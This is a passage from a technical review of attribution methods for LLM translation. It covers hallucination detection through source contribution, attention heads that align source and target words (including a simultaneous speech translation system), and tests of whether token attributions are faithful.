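Unlike Llama 2's, Tower's hallucinations are usually exact copies of an example translation. The ALTI scores for an output token add up to one, so when the model copies an example, that example's score rises at the expense of the source. In one German–English case, the source sentence scored only about a quarter as high as the first example's source side, and the output was that example's translation word for word. The scores therefore indicate when the model is using the wrong part of the prompt, but if it misreads the source or invents something, the source's share need not fall.

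Llama 2 also relies more on the examples when it translates correctly. Its normal source contribution may therefore be lower, which would leave less room for a drop.

With only 10 hallucinations, each one determines a tenth of the AUROC. By a standard approximation, the uncertainty is about 7 points either way for German–English and 12 to 14 for English–Russian. The difference between Tower and Llama 2 in English–Russian is too large to be chance alone, but it depends on an LLM's labels. A study cited by Zaranis and colleagues found that Llama 3 performs about as well as earlier detectors at this task, but with so few cases even a couple of wrong labels would matter.

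Better models produce even fewer hallucinations to study, and TowerInstruct had only 3 full hallucinations in more than 4,300 translations. If the main failure is exact copying, comparing the output with the examples would catch it without attribution. Attribution would be more useful where a model copies only part of an example or rewords it, but the experiment didn't test such cases separately.

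The timing of a drop matters too. On one prompt, Llama 2 and Tower both started with a low source contribution, but only Llama 2's recovered, and Tower copied the first example. A detector that used only the first few words would have flagged both models.

### Raising reliance on the source

If low source contribution causes hallucinations, raising it should reduce them. The simplest approach is to choose among the model's translations without retraining it. In their German–English study, Dale and colleagues generated ten alternatives for each sentence by randomly switching off parts of the network, then picked the one with the highest source contribution, as measured by ALTI+. On 200 test sentences, 55% of which had originally led to hallucinations, this raised the share of correct translations from 20% to 49%, compared with 54% using COMET-QE and 56% using LaBSE. All three methods cut hallucinations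 by a factor of 2.5 to 3. But ALTI+ is poor at ranking good translations, and using it slightly lowered the quality of translations that were already correct.

*Paying More Attention to Source Context* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to change how an LLM translates. It started from an example in which the chat version of Llama 2 was given a Chinese sentence meaning "We just want you to honestly and sincerely say Sorry." The model answered, "Sorry, I'm just an AI and I cannot lie to you." The word "Sorry" had a high score throughout the rest of the output. That doesn't make it the cause, since "Sorry" may itself have come from the source, which the model seems to have taken as a request.

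**Reweighted attention** picks a source position $p_t$ for each output token and strengthens attention around it. Each attention score before the softmax is multiplied by $1+\alpha_t(s)$, where

$$\alpha_t(s) = \omega\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(s-p_t)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) ,$$

Here $s$ is the source position, $\omega$ sets the strength and $\sigma$ sets the width. This formula is flawed because attention scores can be negative. With $\alpha_t(s) = 0.5$, a score of 2 becomes 3, but a score of −2 becomes −3, which reduces attention to that token. Adding a positive amount would avoid the problem.

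**Contrastive decoding** penalises words that are likely even without the source. It chooses the word with the highest value of

$$\log P(y_t \mid \mathbf{x}, \mathbf{y}_{<t}) - \alpha \log P(y_t \mid \mathbf{y}_{<t}) .$$

Suppose "sleeps" has a probability of 0.45 with the German source and 0.40 without it, while "barks" has 0.40 with the source and 0.20 without it. Ordinary decoding selects "sleeps". With $\alpha = 0.5$, the values are −0.34 for "sleeps" and −0.11 for "barks", so "barks" has the higher value and is selected instead. With $\alpha = 1$, the formula is the same contrast that HalOmi used to detect hallucinated words.

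Target-constrained tuning trains the model on each translation twice, once with the full target prefix and once with some of its tokens masked, and penalises differences between the two predictions. Voita and colleagues used a similar method, word dropout, to reduce exposure bias, and it also raised the source contribution.

Zhang and colleagues first tested these methods on sentences that the model was likely to translate unfaithfully. Reweighted attention raised BLEU by an average of 2.1 points over four translation directions, and contrastive decoding raised it by 1.2, but simply adding examples to the prompt raised it by 6.9. On ordinary test sets, the first two methods changed BLEU by at most half a point. Target-constrained tuning did better, gaining 0.3 to 1.6 points over ordinary tuning when both updated only a small set of added parameters.

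They also had people judge 100 sentences:

| Method | Hallucination (%) | Other error (%) | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 64 | 21 | 15 |
| Reweighted attention | 25 | 18 | 57 |
| Contrastive decoding | 26 | 20 | 54 |
| Ordinary instruction tuning | 21 | 12 | 67 |
| Target-constrained tuning | 9 | 15 | 76 |

These improvements are probably smaller than they look. Zhang and colleagues chose the sentences whose original translations were least similar to the source, so almost any change to the model would have produced better ones. The comparison between the two kinds of tuning, in which hallucinations fell from 21% to 9%, is fairer because neither produced the translations used for the selection. Both reweighted attention and target-constrained tuning also raised the source contribution early in the output, which fits the idea that reliance on the source matters. This doesn't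 prove that the higher contribution caused the improvement, since training with masked words changes other things about a model.

### Newer detectors

Most detectors from 2026 target LLMs in general. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) introduces SinkProbe, which predicts hallucinations from how much attention goes to attention sinks. The most useful signals came from tokens that receive high attention and have unusually long value vectors, so they pass on information, unlike a typical sink. SinkProbe outperformed other detectors on most of the models and benchmarks tested. ALTI would also give such tokens high scores, but those scores would be a warning sign only if the tokens lay outside the source.

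Two other papers use measures closer to source contribution. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) trains simple classifiers on two speech models' attention to the audio. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) uses contribution scores to check whether an answer is based on the documents in the prompt. Both learn or build a pattern instead of relying on a single total, which makes sense given what Xu and colleagues found.

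There seems to be no direct comparison of ALTI with these detectors on LLM translations. HalOmi's translations all come from NLLB. *OTTAWA* (2024), which detects hallucinations and omissions through word alignment, used the same 2,865 translations and included ALTI among its baselines. A comparable dataset for LLMs would need human labels and enough failures of each kind, including copied examples, refusals and extra text. The results for Tower and Llama 2 show that a single AUROC can't summarize how well a detector finds all of these failures.

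## Finding word alignments in the attention heads of decoder-only models

Some hallucination detectors, such as OTTAWA, align the words of a translation with those of its source. In an encoder-decoder model, researchers can get a rough alignment from cross-attention. A decoder-only model has only self-attention, which also covers the instruction, any examples and the translation so far, so researchers first have to find the heads that attend to the source sentence.

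Averaging all the heads doesn't work for finding word alignments. *Salute the Classic* (2024) did this over the 32 layers of a Llama 2 translation model. For "Heute gehe ich in den Park." ("Today, I'm going to the park."), the English tokens tended to give most weight to the same German token, "in". *Investigating the translation capabilities of Large Language Models trained on parallel data* (2024) instead examined individual heads by their coverage, which is the total attention a source token receives from the translation. But coverage doesn't show which translated tokens the attention comes from, so a head that attended to the same German word for every English word would give that word high coverage and still be useless for alignment.

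### Scoring heads by alignment

Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Token Alignment Heads*, scored heads by where their strongest attention falls. Papernotes' *Token Alignment Heads*, a summary of the study, gives the details. GPT-4o first linked the tokens of each translation to source tokens, and the researchers kept only links with a confidence above 0.9. The Translation Score of head $h$ is then

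$$\mathrm{TS}_h = \frac{g_h}{m} ,$$

where $m$ is the number of target tokens that have a linked source token. $g_h$ counts how many of them the head gets right, meaning that its highest attention weight falls on the linked source token while the model generates the target token. A head with an average score above 0.1 counts as a token alignment head.

Suppose the model translates "Der Hund bellt." as "The dog is barking." and GPT-4o links every token except "is". A head that gets three of the four linked tokens right has a Translation Score of 0.75, regardless of where it attends for "is". The alignment error rate (AER) would penalise a wrong link from "is", so a Translation Score of 0.9 isn't equivalent to an AER of 10%.

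The threshold of 0.1 is low, since a head can pass while getting nine out of ten tokens wrong. In a word-for-word translation, a head that always attended to the same source word would score 0.05 on a 20-word sentence but 0.2 on a five-word sentence, which is enough to pass.

Even so, according to Papernotes, fewer than 8% of heads qualified in models with 1.7 to 30 billion parameters, and about 3% did in Mistral 7B. Most were in the middle layers. The same heads tended to score highest across language pairs. In Llama 3.1 8B, two language pairs usually shared at least 18 of their top 20 heads.

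The score also depends on the LLM that makes the links. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (Patel, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar score for a different task, in which the model finds a fact in a long English text and states it in another language. Patel and colleagues compared the links made by their LLM, a Qwen 3 model, with human labels for 1,644 Chinese tokens. The LLM found 89% of the human links, but only 67% of its own links were correct. GPT-4o may be more accurate. Patel and colleagues found largely the same heads when they replaced Qwen 3 with GPT-4.1, but the two LLMs could share errors.

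### A simultaneous translator that uses eight heads

Fuxa and Macháček use the Translation Score in AlignAtt4LLM, which translates English talks into German, Italian and Chinese while the speaker is still talking. One model transcribes the speech, a second estimates when each word ended, and Gemma 4 translates the transcript so far. After each new piece of speech, Gemma drafts up to 16 more tokens. The system then has to determine how many to keep, because the end of the draft may be a guess about words the speaker hasn't finished.

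At every step, the prompt consists of a system prompt, the transcript, the instruction to translate, the translation accepted so far, and the new draft, in that order. The software can therefore identify which positions hold the source, which an encoder would have kept separate automatically.

To choose the heads, Fuxa and Macháček had GPT-5-mini align the words of existing translations and calculated a Translation Score for each of Gemma's 336 heads. They kept the eight highest-scoring heads for each language pair. On separate test examples, the eight heads together found the right source token for 90.4% of aligned tokens in German, 91.9% in Italian and 93.5% in Chinese. Using all 336 heads together gave only 66% to 68%.

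The system then recomputes the attention from the draft to the source in these eight heads. Leaving out the mask, the weight that draft token $t$ gives to source token $s$ is

$$\alpha_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(\gamma\, q_t \cdot k_s)}{\sum_j \exp(\gamma\, q_t \cdot k_j)} ,$$

where $q_t$ is the draft token's query, $k_s$ is the source token's key and $\gamma$ is a scaling constant. The sum in the denominator covers every position the head can attend to, so the result matches the model's actual weight up to rounding. The system needs keys from the whole context but queries only from the draft. For 16 draft tokens at the end of a 500-token sequence, that means about 8,000 products per head instead of 125,000 for the full matrix. Gemma took a median of 25 milliseconds per token this way, compared with 64 in a standard implementation that exposes all attention weights.

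Next, the system standardises the weights of each head, averages the heads and smooths the result over neighbouring source tokens. The highest point gives a source position $\hat{s}_t$ for each draft token. The system cuts the draft at the first token for which

$$\hat{s}_t \ge N + b .$$

$N$ is the number of source words the speaker has finished, and $b$ is a margin, which was 1 in the official runs. Suppose the speaker has finished four words, and the peaks for four draft tokens are at positions 1, 2, 6 and 3. The system keeps the first two tokens and discards the rest. It discards even the last one, whose peak is on a finished word, because that token follows a rejected one. (If the cut falls inside a word, the system also removes the incomplete word.)

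Fuxa and Macháček believe they are the first to apply AlignAtt, the encoder-decoder version of this method, to a decoder-only LLM. *DOA* (2026), which appeared a month earlier, does something very similar for LLMs that take audio as input. It extracts the attention from generated text to the audio tokens, which it calls "proxy cross-attention". So Fuxa and Macháček seem to be the first only for LLMs that translate from text.

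### Where the attention goes

Fuxa and Macháček also measured where the draft's attention went in 78 text examples. On average, 9% went to source words the speaker had finished, 8% to source words not yet available, 81% to the rest of the prompt, and 2% to the draft itself. The source received only 17% in total, even though the researchers had selected heads for their alignment with it.

The source's 17% share of the attention may differ from its share of the information. The 81% includes the instruction and the accepted translation, and may include attention sinks, which pass on little information. For example, if the value vectors outside the source were one-fortieth as long as those inside it, the source would account for 89% of the total length of the vectors that attention adds.

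For the parts of the draft that the system accepted, the share on unavailable source words fell from 8% to 1%, partly because the method rejects tokens whose peak lies beyond the available words.

AlignAtt4LLM doesn't need a measure of how much the source contributed. The software can reject tokens that give too little attention to the source, but Fuxa and Macháček set the thresholds for this to zero in the official runs, so only the position of the attention peak mattered.

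### Translation scores and the baseline

The table compares AlignAtt4LLM with the organisers' baseline for the 2026 simultaneous translation task, using the task's development set of 21 academic talks. Each cell gives the BLEU score and, in brackets, the average delay in seconds, excluding computing time. The last column gives the BLEU score when the same models process the complete recording before translating.

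| Language and setting | Baseline | AlignAtt4LLM | Complete recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, short delay | 22.4 (1.8) | 28.8 (2.0) | 38.6 |
| German, long delay | 26.3 (2.6) | 32.6 (3.5) | 38.6 |
| Italian, short delay | 30.6 (1.8) | 40.1 (2.0) | 49.9 |
| Italian, long delay | 37.3 (3.3) | 44.5 (3.5) | 49.9 |
| Chinese, short delay | 40.9 (1.9) | 36.0 (2.0) | 48.5 |
| Chinese, long delay | 43.9 (3.5) | 39.9 (3.3) | 48.5 |

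For German and Italian, AlignAtt4LLM with the short delay beats the baseline with the long one, so the gain isn't just a result of waiting longer. But the comparison is between complete systems, so it can't separate the effect of attention from that of the speech recogniser or the translation model. A fairer test would run the same recogniser and Gemma model with a different stopping rule. LocalAgreement, which earlier LLM systems used, would be a natural choice because it compares successive translations and doesn't use attention.

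Gemma may partly explain the weaker Chinese results, as Fuxa and Macháček suspect, but Chinese also loses the most quality in live translation. With the short delay, its BLEU score is 12.5 points below the score for the complete recording, compared with 9.8 for German and Italian. XCOMET, a neural quality measure, shows the same pattern. The stopping rule or the live transcript may therefore reduce quality more in Chinese.

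One experiment isolates the choice of heads. In English–German, using all 336 heads instead of the best eight gave a slightly higher XCOMET score (0.885 against 0.879) and 0.1 seconds more delay. Fuxa and Macháček present this as evidence that filtering heads matters, but it shows a benefit only in speed, not in translation quality. Using all the heads was also 22 points worse at finding the right source token, so the stopping rule evidently tolerates many alignment errors. A wrong peak does no harm as long as it falls on the correct side of the boundary.

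### Removing alignment heads

A head can match a word alignment without affecting the translation, so researchers also intervene on heads and observe the effect. Liu and colleagues report that removing token alignment heads sharply reduced translation quality, while removing other heads at random had little effect. The largest drop was over 17 BLEU points, according to Papernotes. Disabling the top 30 alignment heads in Llama 3.1 8B made it copy the English source instead of translating it.

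This is good evidence that the heads matter as a group. But disabling a head removes everything it passes on, including information from outside the source. If alignment heads in general attend as much to the rest of the prompt as Gemma's do, some of the damage may be unrelated to alignment.

Patel and colleagues' results make this a real possibility. They disabled the 25 heads that best matched English text to its counterpart in another language, or Chinese text to English, and then tested the models on single-language tasks. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on English exam questions fell from 43.6% to 11.4%, compared with 41.7% after disabling 25 random heads. Liu and colleagues found that the effect on other multilingual tasks varied. Papernotes reports almost no effect on two benchmarks of inference and common sense. The English exam questions required the model to write out its reasoning, which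 gives a disabled head many more chances to cause an error.

### Heads for language and heads for meaning

Other researchers select heads by their effect on the output instead of their attention. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, used path patching, a form of activation patching. They gave Llama 2 7B a prompt to translate a single word, such as "cloud", into Chinese, and a second prompt that replaced the name of the target language with "Nothing". They counted a head as crucial if copying its output from the second prompt into the first changed the correct word's logit by more than 1%.

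Fewer than 5% of heads passed, mostly in layers 12 to 20 and the last two. Disabling these heads one after another greatly reduced accuracy, while disabling random heads changed it by no more than 2%. Zhang and colleagues then sorted the crucial heads by what they attended to. Source heads attended to the word being translated, indicator heads to cues such as the language name or the colon, and positional heads to neighbouring tokens.

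Only the source heads resemble alignment heads, and a prompt with one source word barely tests alignment. A head that attends to "cloud" might be able to pick the right word from many, or it might just attend to the only content word in the prompt. Both prompts also contain "cloud", so comparing them mainly measures the effect of the language name.

Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, extended the approach to whole sentences and separated the choice of language from the preservation of meaning. Their normal prompt had five sample translations without any instruction. In one altered version, the samples were correct translations into a mixture of other languages. In another, they were unrelated sentences in the correct language. For each head $h$, the researchers ran the altered prompt $\tilde{c}$, replaced the head's output $a_h$ with its average $\bar{a}_h$ over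 many normal prompts, and measured the gain for the correct next token $y$:

$$\Delta_h = \log P\big(y \mid \tilde{c},\; a_h \leftarrow \bar{a}_h\big) - \log P(y \mid \tilde{c}) .$$

The heads that helped with mixed languages are called language heads, and those that helped with unrelated sentences are called translation heads. In Gemma 3 12B, fewer than 1% of heads made a marked difference, and the two groups hardly overlapped. The effects of disabling them depended on the direction of translation:

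| Heads disabled | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Language heads | sharp drop in quality; the model mixed several languages | gradual decline; the output stayed in English |
| Translation heads | gradual decline; the model often repeated the source | sharp drop in quality; the output stayed in English |

Lasnier and colleagues attribute the difference to the dominance of English in the training data, which makes English the default. In the reverse intervention, they added the average outputs of about 1% of heads from each group, and the model translated from a prompt with no instruction or examples about as well as it did with an explicit instruction.

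They also compared their heads with those from earlier studies. Four of Zhang and colleagues' top five heads were language heads, as one would expect from prompts that differ in the language name. But none of the token alignment heads that Liu and colleagues had found in a small Qwen model were among the language or translation heads.

Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to the different aims of the two methods. A more specific reason is that the patching method inserts a head's average output over many sentences. An alignment head passes on "Hund" at one step and "bellt" at the next, so its average retains little about any particular word. The method can find heads that signal "translate" or "write French", but it will probably miss heads that supply the word to translate. The absence of alignment heads from the results therefore doesn't show that they are unimportant.

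### Whether an alignment head shows what the model used

Maka and colleagues ran a more direct test by changing a head's attention between specific words instead of disabling the whole head. In EuroLLM 1.7B, one of the heads for which this made no significant difference to pronoun accuracy looks like an alignment head, since it gives much of its attention to the English pronoun when the model is about to translate it.

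Other heads may perform the same function, but the test may also have been unable to detect this head's effect. The model had to choose between pronouns such as "er" and "sie", and the English "it" doesn't indicate which is correct. The head could help the model produce a pronoun without affecting which gender it chooses.

The choice of contrast also affected Maka and colleagues' gradient rankings. When they ranked heads by the gradient of the right pronoun's log-probability alone, the ranking was almost useless for finding heads where more attention would help, with an average precision of 0.005 (1 would mean that all the helpful heads came first). Comparing the right pronoun with the wrong ones raised this to 0.54.

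Attention to a word can even make the model less likely to output that word. In another experiment, the model had to complete sentences such as "Then, Ben and Anna went to the house. Ben gave a drink to" with the right name, here "Anna". The most effective intervention forced one head to attend to the first mention of the wrong name, "Ben". This increased the model's preference for the right name by more than 57%, presumably because the head helps to rule out the name it attends to. Similarly, the peak in an alignment head's attention shows which source word the head attends to, but not whether that word made the output more or less likely.

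The evidence suggests that alignment heads as a group matter for translation, but the attention peak for a single word mainly shows where its counterpart is in the source. Researchers chose these heads for their agreement with word alignments, so agreement on new sentences shows that the pattern is stable, not that it explains the prediction. The Translation Score also leaves out words without a counterpart, such as "by" in the European Parliament example, which are the words most likely to depend on the target prefix.

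To test whether a peak explains a prediction, one could block attention to "bellt" in the selected heads, only from the position that predicts "barks", and check whether "barks" becomes less likely than "sleeps". For simultaneous translation, the peak only has to identify the corresponding source word, so that the system can determine whether the speaker has already said it.

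## Testing whether attributions are faithful

Blocking a few heads' attention to "bellt" would test a claim about only one word. An attribution method scores every input token, and the correct scores are unknown, so researchers test methods indirectly, in four main ways.

| Test | A method does well if | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion and insertion | removing its top-ranked tokens changes the prediction, or keeping only those preserves it | whether the model lost evidence or just received a strange input |
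| Known evidence | it ranks the word that determines the right answer highly | whether the model used that word |
| Substitute model | a new model can predict the output from the top-ranked words alone | whether the original model used those words |
| Student model | its scores help a new model translate | whether the scores describe the original model |

### A deletion test on one sentence

Take "Der Hund bellt." again, with the prefix "The dog", and suppose the model gives "barks" a probability of 0.90. Method A ranks "bellt" first, then "Hund", then "Der". Method B puts "Hund" before "bellt". The test deletes words in each method's order and records the probability of "barks" each time. (The numbers are invented.)

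| Words deleted | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Der Hund.", 0.30 | "Der bellt.", 0.85 |
| 2 | "Der.", 0.20 | "Der.", 0.20 |
| 3 | ".", 0.15 | ".", 0.15 |
| Average drop | 0.68 | 0.50 |

Method A does better on this test. But "Der Hund." is a complete phrase, so the correct continuation of "The dog" is now a full stop. Part of the drop to 0.30 therefore shows only that the model can correctly translate a different source.

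Deleting "Hund" causes a different problem. "Der bellt." is acceptable colloquial German, but the model must continue "The dog" although nothing in the source means "dog". Training pairs each source with its own translation, so such mismatches are rare in the training data. Voita and colleagues found that a prefix that doesn't match the source sharply lowers the source contribution. Deleting a source word may therefore change the balance between source and prefix that the attribution is supposed to describe.

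Many tests instead keep the word's position but set its vector to zero. No real token has a zero vector, and the model doesn't treat the word as absent. In Llama models, a zero vector stays zero after normalisation, so its query, key and value in the first layer are zero. A zero query gives every permitted position the same attention score, so the zeroed word receives an equally weighted average of the words before it. Later tokens still give it some attention, because the softmax turns a score of zero into a positive weight.

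The "remove and retrain" test from computer vision trains a new model on inputs without their top-ranked parts. The new model's training data therefore includes such inputs, but the attributions were computed for the original model.

### Predicting a word from the top-ranked words

*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) trained substitute models on the words that each method ranked highest, according to Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*. The 2020 study then measured how well a substitute model could predict each target word from only the top $k$ words for it.

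The substitute model trains on such short lists, so they aren't out of distribution for it. But the test favors words that reveal the output, whether or not the original model relied on them. With $k = 1$, "bellt" is enough to predict "barks", while "dog" leaves several verbs possible. A method that ranks "bellt" first will score higher even if the original model was mostly continuing from "dog". A bilingual dictionary would also score well, although it contains no information about the original model.

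### Maps that help a student translate

Other tests feed the whole table of scores, called an attribution map, to a new model. In *Quantifying the Overlap*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and Schommer (2025) gave maps from a trained encoder-decoder model, the teacher, to an untrained student with the same design. For each source token, they marked the target token with the highest score. They then multiplied the attention scores in the student's encoder by these marks, in both training and testing.

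They also tried maps that involved no teacher. One marked every pair of source and target tokens that shared a part of speech, such as two nouns. The table gives the students' BLEU scores after training on 200,000 sentence pairs.

| Languages | No map | Saliency | Attention | Value Zeroing | Same part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French–English | 28.8 | 30.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 43.5 |
| Spanish–Italian | 29.1 | 29.1 | 36.7 | 38.4 | 40.6 |
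| German–English | 16.9 | 16.7 | 22.4 | 23.7 | 21.1 |
| English–Danish | 13.9 | 15.4 | 38.7 | 26.4 | 21.9 |

Attention and Value Zeroing helped the student far more than gradient-based saliency did. However, the part-of-speech map beat every attribution method in two of the four language pairs, so a map can help a student a lot without being faithful to any teacher.

The 2026 study compared eight methods on translation from German, French and Arabic into English, with 220,000 training pairs for each language pair. It used the full scores instead of single marks, and two teachers, the small Marian-MT and the larger, multilingual mBART. Multiplication was again the most successful way to combine the maps with the student's attention, and the table gives its German–English BLEU scores. The student had to match a human translation in the first two columns and the teacher's own translation in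 the last.

| Method | Marian-MT, human translation | mBART, human translation | Marian-MT, its own translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 25.8 | 26.1 | 54.6 |
| GradientSHAP | 29.1 | 24.9 | 59.7 |
| Input × Gradient | 33.7 | 28.2 | 66.5 |
| Saliency | 33.8 | 28.4 | 66.6 |
| DeepLIFT | 34.2 | 28.4 | 66.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 35.4 | 28.8 | 67.3 |
| Layer Gradient × Activation | 37.7 | 32.2 | 70.0 |
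| Attention | 45.8 | 39.0 | 75.4 |
| Value Zeroing | 45.8 | 51.4 | 74.2 |

The same three methods also performed best in French and Arabic. Random maps lowered BLEU by 2 to 3 points and nearly diagonal maps lowered it by 3 to 4, so the gains depend on what the maps contain.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues treat the last column as their test of faithfulness because the student has to reproduce the teacher's translation, which is a better target than a human one. But the student also receives the attribution map during testing, and that map was made using the teacher's translation. A map that simply encoded the translation would score nearly perfectly without explaining how the teacher produced it.

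They also trained a separate network, the Attributor, to reproduce each method's maps from the source and target sentences alone. The better it identified the three highest-scoring source tokens for each target token, the more that method's maps helped the student, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.97 across the methods. This suggests that the student benefits most from maps that are largely predictable from the two sentences, without access to the teacher. These maps may still be faithful, because the teacher's behaviour also depends on those sentences. But a map that faithfully recorded behaviour peculiar to one teacher would be hard to predict and would probably rank low.

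The set-up also favours some methods for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. Layer Gradient × Activation applies the same calculation as Input × Gradient, but at the encoder's last layer instead of its input. That change alone raised BLEU from 33.7 to 37.7. None of the three leading methods traces its scores back through the encoder to the input tokens. ALTI+ and LRP were designed to do this, but neither study included them.

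The 2026 study also rescaled each target word's scores to run from 0 to 1. A word that came mostly from the prefix, such as "by" after "begin", then looks as dependent on the source as any other word. The test therefore can't show whether a method measures the source contribution correctly.

Finally, the ranking depends on where the map enters the student. Most maps lowered BLEU when applied in cross-attention, although that would seem the natural place for a map that links source tokens to target tokens. In French–English, multiplying cross-attention by the Integrated Gradients map raised BLEU by 4.7 points, while multiplying it by the attention map lowered BLEU by 7.2. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suspect that the fixed map misleads the student once the student's translation departs from the expected one.

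The gains came from the encoder, whose attention links source tokens to each other. The 2025 study padded the maps with zeros to make them fit. A score linking the third source word to the second target word then affects how the third source word attends to the second source word. This may give the encoder a hint about the word order of the translation, which would be useful but wouldn't explain the teacher.

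### Finding the word that determines the verb

Subject-verb agreement provides evidence without relying on a second model. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* used about 29,000 English examples in which a model prefers a singular or plural verb. Each method divided the difference between the two verb forms' logits among the preceding words, and the researchers checked how highly the method ranked the subject. They counted only cases where the model chose the right form.

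The table gives the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the subject always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second. The LRP here is a version for Transformers that holds the attention weights fixed. The study excluded the LRP of Voita and colleagues because it keeps total relevance constant only by rescaling and can be numerically unstable.

| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
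|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| LRP | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| AttnLRP | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Gradient | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Random scores | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

ALTI-Logit is best on GPT-2 and AttnLRP on Llama, and the researchers couldn't explain the reversal. In their sample heat maps for Llama, ALTI-Logit assigned high attribution to the start-of-text token, which could push the subject from first to second place. That can't be the whole reason, because the subject was also less often among the top two tokens for Llama 3.2 1B (69% of cases) than for GPT-2 small (87%).

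The choice of labels affects the scores as much as the choice of method. The original ALTI-Logit study ran a similar test, but it marked the first subject in the sentence as the right answer, even if that subject belonged to a different verb. It reported a score of about 0.60 for ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 small, compared with 0.81 on the corrected data. That difference is twice the gap between ALTI-Logit and LRP on the same model.

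Even correct labels show only which word should determine the verb. In "The dogs in the parks bark", a model could choose "bark" because of "parks" and still be right. A faithful method would then rank "parks" first and be marked wrong. Testing only sentences like "The dog in the parks barks", where relying on "parks" would lead to the wrong verb form, would reduce this problem.

### Layer-wise Target Propagation

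Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, introduced a method that can score both input tokens and internal components. It takes the learned vector of the chosen word and carries it backwards through the layers:

$$\boldsymbol{t}^{\text{mid}} = \boldsymbol{t}^{(l+1)} + g_{\text{FF}}\big(\boldsymbol{t}^{(l+1)}\big), \qquad \boldsymbol{t}^{(l)} = \boldsymbol{t}^{\text{mid}} + g_{\text{attn}}\big(\boldsymbol{t}^{\text{mid}}\big) .$$

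Here $g_{\text{FF}}$ and $g_{\text{attn}}$ are linear approximations of the feed-forward and attention blocks, run in reverse. The vector that reaches the bottom represents the direction a token's input vector would have to point in to raise the word's logit. A token's score is the dot product of that vector and the token's input vector.

Each block has a content path, which carries information, and a control path, which determines how much of it passes. In attention, the values are content, while the queries and keys are control. The method gives each path half the weight. On one evaluation dataset, token scores were most accurate when the content path got 50 to 70% of the weight.

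The researchers tested token scores by removing tokens, which meant setting their input vectors to zero. "Disruption" is the average probability of the right answer after removing the top-ranked tokens, and "recovery" is the average after removing all the others. The table gives recovery minus disruption for Llama 3.1 8B on factual statements (Known 1000), reading comprehension (SQuAD) and film reviews (IMDb).

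| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |
| Attention in the last layer | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| Attention, average of all layers | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Random scores | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Attention rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| Information Flow Routes | −4.3 | 12.4 | −0.5 |

Attention rollout did worse than random scores on factual statements, and Information Flow Routes did worse than random on two of the three datasets. Raw attention from the last token did much better than either. Rollout's poor result is consistent with its drift towards early tokens in deep models with a causal mask. The test didn't include ALTI, so the result may not apply to it. The test also left out AttnLRP, although the new method uses AttnLRP's softmax rule.

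Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge that zero vectors may create unfamiliar inputs. They checked their scores for 1,024 attention heads against the results of activation patching, which doesn't need zero vectors. The correlation was 0.80, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. This is good support for the head scores, but it doesn't test the token scores in the table.

Their component tests show another weakness of recovery as a measure. On sentences that end with a person's name, keeping only a tiny fraction of the top-ranked heads and neurons raised the right answer's probability to over 140% of its normal value, because components that normally oppose the answer were missing. A set of components that reproduced the model's behaviour would give about 100%, so the set with the highest recovery isn't necessarily the most faithful.

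### HETA and the case against gradients

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) argues that first-order methods, which use only the gradient, are unsuited to decoder-only models. A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, so it can be zero even when a larger change would matter. For example, $f(x) = x^2$ has zero gradient at $x = 0$, but moving to $x = 1$ raises it by 1. The second derivative, which measures curvature, recovers this change exactly: $\tfrac12 \cdot 2 \cdot 1^2 = 1$.

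HETA therefore includes curvature in its score for token $i$:

$$\mathrm{Attr}_i = M_i\,\big(0.5\,S_i + 0.5\,I_i\big) .$$

$S_i$ measures how strongly the log-probability of the next word curves as token $i$'s vector changes. $I_i$ measures how much the model's predictions change when the researchers mask token $i$. $M_i$ combines attention rollout with the lengths of value vectors, so tokens with little attention flowing to the prediction get low scores.

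The objection to gradients is sound, but using the curvature at a single point only partly solves the problem. In one of their own examples, $\log(1+e^z)$, the slope and curvature at $z = -10$ are both about 0.000045. Moving to $z = 2$ raises the function by 2.13, but the slope alone predicts a rise of 0.0005, and adding the curvature increases this to only 0.004. The masking term can detect such changes because it changes the input. $S_i$ also covers only the curvature within one token's vector, so if "barks" depends on the combination of "dog" and "bellt", the formula omits the relevant curvature between those two tokens.

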